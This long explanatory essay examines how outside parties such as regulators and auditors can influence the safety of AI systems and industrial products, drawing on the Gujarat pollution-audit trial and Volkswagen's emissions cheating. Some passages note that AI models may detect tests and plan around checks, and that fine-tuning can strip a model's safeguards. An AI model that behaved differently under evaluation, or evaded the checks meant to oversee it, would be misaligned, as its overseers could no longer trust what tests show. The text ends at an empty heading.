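# Regulatability: when outsiders can influence the safety of systems they do not control

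## What it means to influence the safety of a system from outside

Regulatability is the degree to which people outside an organisation can change how safe its system is. Outsiders are anyone with an interest in the system's safety who does not build, own or run it. They include regulators, courts, auditors, university researchers, journalists and members of the public, such as air passengers or people who live downwind of a factory. Their influence varies widely. A bank supervisor can freeze a product or take away a licence, while someone who tests a chatbot at home can publish the results and hope that the developer reads them.

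The idea grew out of a 1990s argument about whether governments could regulate the internet. Many lawyers and activists held that they could not, because cyberspace resisted control by nature. In *Code v2*, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig (2006) replied that the network did not have to be that way. He defined "regulability" as a government's capacity to regulate behaviour within its proper reach. To regulate well, he wrote, a government has to know who someone is, where they are and what they are doing, and the early internet offered no simple way to find out.

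Lessig's clearest example is a pair of university networks. At the University of Chicago in the mid-1990s, anyone could plug a machine into a wall socket and go online anonymously. Harvard Law School admitted only registered machines and monitored their use, so it could trace an action to a person, which Chicago could not. The difference came from choices that administrators at each university had made. Lessig concluded that regulability depends on design and is a matter of degree, since one place can be more regulable than another, or than it used to be. Both points apply to outsiders and the systems they worry about, as well as to governments and internet users. A company that keeps no logs has made itself harder to influence, and a law requiring logs can reverse that choice.

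### Influence, control and paperwork

Outsiders seldom control a system, but they can still influence it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, use "control" only for operational measures that act before or during a system's use and prevent a failure. They use "oversight" for detecting failures, remedying them or creating incentives to avoid the next one. Oversight prevents harm only if somebody has control. For example, a team that finds a dangerous flaw before release must still rely on someone with authority over the system to fix the flaw or withhold the system.

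*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as requiring identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or constrain the action while that can still change the outcome. These people must also answer for failing to do so. A journalist does not have control by this standard, but a newspaper story can still influence a system by leading its manufacturer to redesign a part.

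Outside influence shows in changes to the system, but organisations often produce a document instead. Sociologists have long observed that organisations adopt structures that make them look legitimate while their daily practice stays the same. Rosenbacke and colleagues list typical forms: a committee that has no effect on decisions, a binding policy that staff routinely bypass, and a supervisor who is independent on paper but cannot get the information needed to intervene. Manheim and Homewood describe a version specific to automation, in which a person "in the loop" approves each computer decision but the process leaves no room for judgement. Such practices are usually called paper compliance, which means meeting the form of a rule without changing the system.

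To tell whether an outsider has influenced a system's safety, we have to ask what about the system would have been different without them. That is often hard to establish, because a company may have planned the change anyway. A filed safety report can be useful even if the system stays the same. It gives the next investigator somewhere to start, and where the law punishes false statements, a prosecutor can use it to hold the company to what it said.

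### Six questions

Six questions settle most of how much influence an outsider has, whatever the industry.

1. What can the outsider see?
2. Who appoints and pays them?
3. What standard do they judge by?
4. What can they compel?
5. Do they have the skill and the will to use that power?
6. Does it come in time?

The first two stem from what economists call the principal–agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, who knows more and wants something slightly different. Rosenbacke and colleagues find layers of these relationships in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Society relies on governments, governments on developers, and boards on executives. Appointing a supervisor reduces one of these problems but creates another, since the supervisor may depend on the company for information, access and expertise. The dependence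 is worse if the company also pays the supervisor. Enron, for example, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen millions, Andersen signed off on Enron's books, and both firms collapsed.

The third and fourth questions come from the study of public accountability. Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, separates answerability, the duty to explain and justify one's conduct, from the possibility of consequences. A developer that must publish a safety report is answerable. A bad report can have consequences only if there is a standard for judging it and someone with the power to act on that judgement. The strongest such power is stop power, the legal or contractual ability to halt a product, release or activity.

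The fifth question is needed because a regulator may have a power and not use it. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described regulators who begin with conversation and escalate only when that fails. They follow an escalation ladder, a known sequence from a question to a warning, an order, a fine and a ban. The milder steps work because the company believes the regulator will escalate if they fail. If the company stops believing this, a warning has no force. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers over Credit Suisse, used many of them and voiced concerns for years. It never used its strongest powers, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

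The sixth question is whether feedback arrives early enough for whoever steers the system to correct a deviation. A regulator that gets its evidence after the harm can only punish it. To prevent harm from an irreversible decision, the regulator needs the evidence before the decision is made.

Rosenbacke and colleagues press hardest on the fourth question. In their account, organisations give control away one delegation at a time, rather than having AI take it, until nobody is in a position to refuse. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to say in public who inside the organisation can say no and who answers for saying yes, who outside checks the decision and what they can do when they disagree, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They count an answer only if it includes a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone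 has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has).

They also propose that each consequential decision have a named owner. A supervisor paid from a pooled fund would have authority to halt a short list of actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. Without that authority, they argue, even an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's, is still only an auditor. Developers would publish how long each system took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The first step is publication, which one company can do alone, followed by a contract and eventually a statute. Bank supervision in the United States took a similar path: the New York clearing house examined its member banks and expelled some before statutory supervision took its place.

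The paper's argument is better as a diagnosis than as proof of a remedy. Its main support is a list of fifty older checks, from the football referee to quarantine, chosen as illustrations. The list can show that societies keep giving some people the authority to say no, but not how often those people succeeded. The paper concedes that no theory it cites establishes that its measures will work, and discloses that three of its authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. Focusing strictly on stops would also miss researchers whose published findings persuade a developer to withdraw a feature. The paper partly concedes this when it describes the most informative number as how many decisions changed after a challenge, before any stop was needed.

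### When a penalty deters

Many regulators cannot halt a product quickly and work through penalties instead. The economics of law enforcement offers a simple condition for when this succeeds. A company that cares only about money will comply if

*p* × *q* × *F* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects a violation, *q* the chance that a detected violation leads to a sanction, *F* the penalty and *C* the cost of complying.

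Suppose, for illustration, that proper safety testing costs a developer $4 million a year. If the developer skips it, the regulator has a one in five chance of noticing, imposes a sanction in half of the cases it notices, and can fine the company $30 million. The expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $3 million, so the company can expect to save $1 million by skipping the tests. Doubling any one of the three factors raises the expected penalty to $6 million and makes testing cheaper. A large maximum fine, like those in the European Union's AI Act, raises only the size of the fine, *F*. If nobody outside can see the violation, the probability of detection, *p*, is close to zero, and almost no fine is large enough.

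Suppose the company can instead comply only on paper, by spending $0.2 million on an impressive report that lowers the chance of detection to one in twenty. Its expected cost is then $0.2 million plus 0.05 × 0.5 × $30 million, or $0.95 million. This is less than the cost of either honest testing or open defiance, however aggressively the regulator pursues companies that file nothing. Real testing costs the company less only if inspectors detect hollow reports more than about one time in four. In this example, the regulator would do better to spend its money on people who can read reports critically than on pursuing missing ones.

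The condition does not account for reputation, conscience or companies that would go bankrupt before paying. It also assumes that money can compensate for harm, which is least plausible for the worst accidents.

### Three kinds of access

The chance of detection depends heavily on what outsiders can access. With black-box access, they can only give a system inputs and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine the inside, which for an AI model means its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and its internal activity. Documentary access lets them see records such as training data, logs and test results, and question staff. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this last kind "outside-the-box" access and also describes grey-box access, which gives a partial view of the inside.

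Their first argument against relying on black-box tests is that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs and must guess which ones matter. Tests can therefore prove that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, prove that none does. The results can also mislead, because a developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

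Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. Without access to the model's internals, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether the model's internal activity differs between users who call themselves conservative and users who call themselves liberal. If no classifier can tell the two groups apart from that activity, the model has no basis for pandering, and this is much stronger evidence than any number of transcripts. White-box access also permits fine-tuning, a short period of extra training. Researchers have found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures, so an auditor who can fine-tune a model may discover abilities that the developer had only hidden.

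Documentary access lets outsiders answer questions that the other two kinds of access cannot. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that had gone unnoticed. Internal test reports show what a developer knew and how it responded, which matters in deciding who should answer for a failure.

Some people think outsiders need less than this. When Google lobbied on the EU's draft AI law in 2021, it claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access more carefully, as the minimum that an audit needs. It argues that this access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, works whatever the system's internal design, and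 makes it easy to query the system repeatedly. The two papers disagree less than it seems, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The weakest claim in the 2024 paper's defence is that black-box results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice, which assumes the system acts the same way under test as in use. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that frontier AI breaks older forms of checking partly because a system can read the check and plan around it.

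In practice, outsiders mostly get the minimum access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access is typical of current third-party evaluations, meaning those by bodies that are neither the company nor the state. Regulators may have no more access after an accident. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator who arrives after the incident as its standard example of a black-box investigator. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds time as a separate constraint. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments in the paper's classification last more than 20 working days.

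Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its safety filters learns how to get around those filters, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run white-box analyses through a software interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site in a secure room. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who examine nuclear facilities on site. Casper and colleagues admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is at once comprehensive, flexible and secure.

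### Whether outsiders can regulate AI at all

To get access to a system, regulators must know whom to ask. Scherer (2016), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, doubted that they always would. The major public risks of the twentieth century, such as nuclear power and industrial pollution, came from expensive plants with workers on site, so regulators had little trouble finding them. AI research could be discreet, done by one person with a laptop. It could be diffuse, with collaborators scattered across countries, and discrete, with parts that strangers had built separately and years apart. It was also opaque, because outsiders might be unable to detect a harmful feature in the finished product. His example was a popular open-source machine-learning library, to which users had made more than 18,000 modifications by April 2015, some by people whose location was unknown. A company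 that disliked its national rules could also move the work abroad.

Scherer also gave the main counterargument. Large companies were already buying AI laboratories, and if computing power proved crucial, only governments and big corporations would be able to build the strongest systems. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) based a policy proposal on this point. Rules could target the small, resource-intensive group of frontier models, which regulators might first identify by the amount of computation used in training, and developers would have to register and report. The paper acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise for a statute, and that better data or algorithms could produce a leading model with less computation.

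The evidence since then favours the second view on who developers are and where they work, two of the three things that Lessig said a regulator must know. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic alone entered computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Spending on that scale gets noticed, so frontier developers can hardly hide who they are, or hide for long where they work. Scherer's point about opacity still stands for the third thing, what they are doing.

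Openly released weights revive much of the rest of Lessig's worry. *The Limits in Open Code* (Lessig, 1999) gives the earlier example of a request by the French government to Netscape, the maker of a web browser, to alter its encryption so that the authorities could read protected traffic. Netscape had already opened the browser's source code to the public, so any user who disliked the French version could swap it for a clean one, and there was little the company could do to make the change effective. Lessig argued that the more of the internet's software was open, the less governments could regulate through it. He meant this as a tendency, which other changes in the network's design might offset, and he thought it could be a healthy check on state power.

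Much the same is true of a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that once the weights are public, there is no company where a supervisor could be stationed. But publication also gives every researcher white-box access without needing permission. Open release therefore improves the answer to the first of the six questions and makes the answer to the fourth much worse. After release, a regulator can act only on the people and firms that use the model.

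### How a weak rule can lower safety

Rules on a model's users raise a separate difficulty, which *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies with a game between two companies. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both. The developer of a general-purpose model then chooses how much to invest in its performance and safety. Next, a specialist, such as a firm that adapts the model for hospitals, adds more of either and sells the product. The two companies share the revenue.

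In the simplest case, each unit of final safety earns 1, which the companies split equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds. (Performance works the same way and does not affect the result.) A company that adds *x* gains 0.5*x* − *x*² from its own effort, which is greatest at *x* = 0.25. Without regulation, both companies add 0.25 and the product's safety reaches 0.5. The developer receives half of the 0.5 earned and pays 0.0625, so its net gain from safety is 0.1875.

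Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.4, which it already exceeds. The developer can now add no safety at all. The specialist would then choose to add only 0.25, but the law requires it to add 0.4. The developer receives 0.2, pays nothing, and is better off than before. The rule has lowered safety from 0.5 to 0.4. In this example, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 has the same effect.

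Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. If the law requires 0.5 from the developer and 1.0 from the finished product, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company earns 0.25 from it, compared with 0.1875 without any rule. The companies could not reach this result without a law to make their agreement binding, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would do better to raise safety only to 0.75, and the developer would foresee this.

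Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety floor on the specialist backfires in every game of this type, with squared costs, in which both companies would have invested in performance and safety without it. Letting the companies bargain over the revenue split did not remove the effect in their simulations. A rule on the developer alone never backfired. The model is much simpler than any actual market. It puts safety on a single scale and assumes that everyone follows the rules. It also assumes that a specialist can add safety but never reduce it, although the paper cites evidence that further training by specialists can erode a model's safeguards. The paper offers no data on whether developers have reduced their safety investment in response to such a floor. Still, the model undermines the common assumption that a modest standard, set below what companies already achieve, can at worst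 have no effect.

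## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire outside auditors, who measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains and report to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The Gujarat High Court ordered these audits, on top of the board's own inspections, after farmers sued the state in 1995 for letting industry dump waste into an irrigation canal. This history comes from *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the research described here. The board oversees about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect them all.

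Auditors in Gujarat depended for work on the factories they audited, which made the state a good place to test whether outside auditors report differently when someone else appoints and pays them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in a two-year field experiment that they designed with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

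### The ordinary system

Under the ordinary rules, a factory chose its auditor, agreed on a price and paid the auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled water and air, and sent a report to the factory and the board by the following February. The safeguards looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to audit, and a factory that filed nothing risked closure.

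Auditors and factories told the researchers that a report cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and factories that disclosed what they paid reported an average of about 24,000. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have taken all the readings they reported. Few people involved believed the reports. The board treated its review of them as a formality, and industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the board never followed them up, but lost.

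To find out what the plants emitted, the researchers had engineering colleges repeat the measurements at a sample of plants under the ordinary audit system. The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found 19% in that band and 59% above the limit.

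Readings can bunch just below a limit without fraud. A factory might aim for just under the limit to save money on filters, or officials might have set the limit where most factories already stood. But in either case the colleges' readings would have bunched too, and they did not. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, apparently because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a safe number than to measure, even when the true reading would have made the client look better. Across all the pollutants compared, the colleges put about 56% of readings within the limit, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

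### The four parts of the reform

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories that produced a lot of wastewater. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and kept the other 240 under the existing rules.

First, factories could no longer choose their auditors. The researchers invited all certified audit firms to take part, got more offers than they needed, and assigned factories to firms by lottery. A reputation for leniency no longer brought in business, and a factory could not dismiss an auditor who gave it a bad report.

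Each auditor also received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool that the researchers had raised. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit, and was nearly twice what factories under the old rules said they paid.

Colleges then made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the chance that a reading would be re-measured but not when.

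In the second year the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. They scored each auditor by the gap between the audit readings and the colleges' readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 in every 100 readings to about 5. Some cheating probably continued. Auditors at reformed plants still put 39% of dust readings in the band just under the limit, where the colleges found 14%.

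Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (15 of the 34 firms in the second year). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new rules, so the effect was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest firms. This comparison also makes it unlikely that higher fees worked just by making firms richer, since a firm had the extra money when it audited its ordinary clients too.

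The factories then cleaned up somewhat. About six months after the last audit visit, emissions at reformed plants were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than at the others. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) For biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen microbes use to break down the waste in water, a drop of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the whole legal limit of 30. But plants that discharged without further treatment averaged 191, so one of them could cut its reading by 43 and still be far over the limit. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Most of the improvement was in water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

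Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, because the board punished severe violations far more often than small ones. When its inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases, compared with more than 70% for readings above ten times the limit. Honest audits raised the chance of detection for every plant, but only the worst offenders were likely enough to be punished to meet the deterrence condition.

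The pollution result is weaker than the reporting result. It depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping these readings lowered the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings are real, because the same plants had long records of violations. They also estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers far from definitive. The trial lasted only two years, and they warn that over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

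### Why the trial cannot say which part worked

Every reformed plant got the whole package of changes. Testing each change separately would have meant splitting 473 factories into groups too small to give meaningful estimates. The experiment therefore shows that the package worked, but not that changing who paid the auditor would have been enough on its own.

The researchers doubt that any one of the reforms would have been enough alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money or share it with the factory. If there are checks but the factory still picks the auditor, a reputation for leniency still brings in business. Random assignment helps little if the fee is too low to pay for measurements.

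There is suggestive evidence about two parts of the reform, the pay for accuracy and the surprise repeat measurements. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution at reformed plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations after a steady decline, with no comparable jump at ordinary plants. The bonus was not randomised, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the jump. The researchers also found that auditors reported more accurately for their ordinary clients soon after a college had made a surprise repeat measurement at one of them. This evidence, which they call tentative, suggests that the risk of a check matters in itself.

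### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012, but the audit system was still based on a court order, so they needed the court's consent, which came only in 2015. From January of that year the board assigned auditors at random and set their fees, but it did not introduce the on-site repeat measurements. As of 2019, according to 3ie, officials were still scrutinising the audit reports themselves, and a former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later.

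So Gujarat kept the two parts that, by the researchers' reasoning, are easiest to undermine with side payments when the third is missing. The brief gives no measurements of the reports' accuracy since 2015. It would be a mistake to credit Gujarat's current system with the trial's 80% figure.

Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted widely on their own versions of the reform but changed nothing. The idea was harder to copy there because the states had no corps of auditors to reassign, their rules required factories only to certify their own compliance once a year, and anyone could have challenged a new system in court.

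India's central government has since taken up private auditing on a much larger scale. Its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 create a national profession of registered environment auditors. The National Productivity Council, under the commerce ministry, will examine, register and monitor them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *National Productivity Council To Act As Designated Agency For Environment Audit*. In January 2026 the environment ministry allowed these auditors to visit factories and verify compliance, and made factories' operating permits valid until cancelled. Environmentalists quoted in Hindustan Times' *Indian govt amends environmental guidelines to slash industrial red tape* worry that this could give industry free rein. The legal commentary *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, in Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors'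 credibility. Certification may not be enough either, since Gujarat's auditors were certified and still invented readings. Unannounced repeat measurements would be a better sign than certification that the national system can be trusted.

### More inspections, little change

The same team tested a simpler remedy at the same time, sending government inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that doubling the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants, with the extra visits also assigned at random, raised compliance only slightly. Some factories just above the legal limit moved to just below it, but inspectors found as many plants at five or ten times the limit in the group with extra inspections as in the group without. To keep the two experiments separate, the researchers measured the audit reform's effect on pollution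 only at plants that did not receive the extra inspections.

This was surprising because factories had already installed the cleaning equipment that the board required, the equipment worked well when they ran it, and the board sometimes closed plants. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* attributes the result to the board punishing only the worst polluters, many of which its inspectors were already visiting. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those the board expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. An extra visit at random therefore usually went to an average plant, which the board would not have punished even if inspectors had visited every day. The article compares this to a traffic police force that impounds the cars of one in a hundred speeding drivers, so that only people driving at 100 miles an hour have much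 to fear, however many patrols there are.

To measure the value of the board's judgement in choosing which plants to inspect, the researchers built a model in which the regulator gets a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. They estimated the model with data from the trial and simulated different ways of choosing targets. In the simulations, inspections that the board assigned itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. The economists Kang and Silveira similarly estimate that if California's water pollution regulators could not tailor penalties to the polluter, enforcement costs would rise and compliance would fall among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

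The threefold figure comes from the simulation, because no plant in the trial received extra visits chosen by the board. The simulation also assumes a regulator that wants to cut pollution as much as possible. An official who chooses which plants to inspect can also skip a friend's plant, which is one reason to assign inspections by lottery.

The results of the two Gujarat trials are not easy to reconcile. Honest audits led the dirtiest plants to clean up, yet the board supposedly already knew which plants those were. It may have known less than it needed to. Duflo and colleagues find that the board's information was poor even with good targeting. Its inspections were spot checks of around half an hour, whereas an auditor spent about a day at the plant in each of three seasons. Chance may also have played a part, since much of the measured fall in pollution depended on a few extreme plants.

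### Random inspections in California

Random inspections have worked elsewhere. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 California workplaces picked at random for safety inspections with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. The inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees (Levine, 2012, testimony to a US congressional committee). The researchers found no harm to employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firms' survival, although a study of this size could miss small effects. According to Scientific American's *Job Killer?*, they estimated that extending such inspections nationwide would save about $6 billion.

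The results differ from Gujarat's partly because the studies made different comparisons. The California study compared inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, while the Gujarat trial compared more inspections with fewer, at plants whose regulator was already visiting the worst offenders. Incentives probably matter too. An employer saves money on compensation when fewer workers get hurt, so it may benefit when an inspector points out a dangerous machine. A textile mill pays more to run its water treatment properly, and the benefit goes to people downstream.

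A regulator can also combine targeting with random selection. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial in which the same three researchers studied a federal programme that sends inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces, where injury rates are two to four times the US average.

### What other industries can borrow

The conflict of interest is the part of the Gujarat case that generalises most easily. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. They cite Strobl and Xia, who compared the credit ratings that two agencies gave the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed most where the company-paid agency plausibly had the most business at stake. Reform has still been slow. Three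 former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 did not require it.

The remedy is harder to apply in other fields, because it depends on measuring the same thing twice. In Gujarat, two teams with the same instruments could sample the same drain ten days apart, and a large gap between an auditor's readings and a college's, over many samples, was good evidence that the auditor had cheated. But two accountants who disagree about whether a loan will be repaid may both be honest. Where the work depends on judgments like these, there is no agreed reading on which to base pay for accuracy, and an auditor might learn to guess what the checker will say. A pooled fund for the people who evaluate AI systems, like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors, would by itself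 copy only one of the four parts of the Gujarat reform.

Gujarat also had a settled legal limit of 150 milligrams of dust, so an auditor who recorded 400 had documented a violation. Where the law requires only "reasonable" safety, an honest report may lead to a dispute over what counts as reasonable.

The auditors couldn't force factories to do anything, but in the year before the trial the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants that filed audits. Factories therefore had good reason to care what the auditors wrote. Accurate reports might change very little where a regulator has no such record of penalizing plants.

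The board received each audit report weeks or months after the visits. That delay was tolerable for steady pollution, because a dirty factory can still clean up next season, but it would not be tolerable for a risk like a chemical explosion.

Some details would need to vary by industry. A financial auditor can take a long time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know the client is expensive. They also note that when a few big audit firms dominate a market, each has more reputation to lose and may be more careful. They doubt this would be enough, because recent history in the United States suggests that even a very concentrated market will not keep reports reliable without a regulator watching.

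## Volkswagen's diesel cars: independent measurement and the power to refuse a certificate

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who wrote down false numbers, the regulators who certified Volkswagen's diesel cars in the United States had accurate ones, because the laboratory's instruments worked and the cars ran cleanly there. On the road, the same cars emitted many times the legal limit. Volkswagen had sold them for nearly five years before anyone outside the company measured the discrepancy.

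### Software that recognised the test

Under the Clean Air Act, a manufacturer may not sell a new car in the United States without a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and it needs a new one for each model year. California's regulator, the California Air Resources Board (CARB), issues a separate approval. The manufacturer must submit results from a standard laboratory test and describe every device that adjusts the emission controls in response to speed, temperature or anything else the car senses. Some of these devices are legitimate, for instance because they protect the engine from damage. A device that weakens the controls in normal driving without such a justification is a "defeat device", and the EPA will not certify a car that has one.

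In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers (a dynamometer) through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised the sequence. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and cut them back at other times, when the car's emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and respiratory illness, sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Volkswagen accepted this account as true in its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

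The project began in 2006, when supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel that met the American limits due in 2007 and still appealed to enough buyers. They borrowed the idea for the cheating software from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. Audi's larger 3.0-litre engine cleaned its exhaust with a urea solution. Cheating allowed cars with this engine to inject less of the solution on the road, so they could have a smaller tank, a bigger boot and longer gaps between services. Some engineers objected to the software. After a briefing on it in November 2006, a supervisor told the staff to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

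In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained exhaust systems that could not withstand long periods of clean running. They reprogrammed the cars to start in road mode and added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen put the new software into cars already on the road and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

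Laboratory tests are a reliable guide to a car's emissions on the road only if the car behaves the same way in both places. This condition fails when the car can detect the test and someone has a reason to make it behave differently during the test. The same problem arises with AI models that detect signs of a test. Repeating the test does not help, because every diesel Volkswagen in the country would have passed the EPA's standard cycle.

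Regulators had already found defeat devices in heavy diesel engines on a large scale in 1998, according to ICCT's *A Historical Review of the U.S. Vehicle Emission Compliance Program*. The EPA responded with rules that made manufacturers test trucks on the road with portable instruments. These tests became mandatory in 2007, but the agency still relied on laboratory tests for cars.

### Road tests for $69,387

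The outsiders who found the discrepancy had set out to show that diesels could be clean. Road tests in Europe had already found diesel cars emitting far more NOx than in the laboratory, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to convince European legislators that manufacturers could do better. It decided to test European diesels sold in the United States because emission limits were stricter there. In late 2012 it hired engineers at West Virginia University, who had proposed a programme costing about $194,000 and received $69,387 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

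In spring 2013 Thompson, Carder and colleagues drove a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW on five routes in California, with a portable measuring system on board. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) reported NOx emissions at 15 to 35 times the limit for the Jetta and 5 to 20 times for the Passat. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on a hilly route, where it reached about ten times the limit. The Passat also averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres to Washington State and back.

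Both Volkswagens had passed the standard test in CARB's laboratory, the Jetta at half the limit and the Passat at a little over a third. Cold engines could not explain the gap between the laboratory and road results, since the road tests started with warm engines, which should emit less. The BMW's results made it hard to blame the roads or diesel technology in general. The engineers still limited their conclusions to the three cars, and suggested that part of the Jetta's excess arose because cleaning its soot filter interfered with its NOx trap.

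The testers used only black-box access and asked Volkswagen for nothing. Their tests worked because they chose inputs that the software's designers had not planned for. But the tests could show only that the cars behaved differently on the road. To find out why, somebody had to see the software or get an explanation from the people who wrote it.

### More than a year of false explanations

The team presented its results at a workshop on 30 March 2014. Two weeks later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's indictment of six Volkswagen managers, an email was circulating inside the company with a warning that some presenters suspected the cars could detect when they were on a dynamometer. CARB, working with the EPA, began asking Volkswagen increasingly specific questions about the gap and tested cars itself.

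Volkswagen formed a task force to prepare the answers, and its supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. On 28 April 2014 the task force briefed a supervisor on the fines per car the company could face if regulators found the software. In October employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the readings.

In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that was supposed to fix the problem. Prosecutors later alleged that the company knew the recall left the defeat device in place, as The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reported. CARB tested repaired cars in the spring of 2015 and found that their emissions on the road still far exceeded the limit. Meanwhile the 2015 models had gone on sale. The agencies could have withheld certificates a year earlier than they did, but they kept asking questions instead.

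### Why the certificate worked

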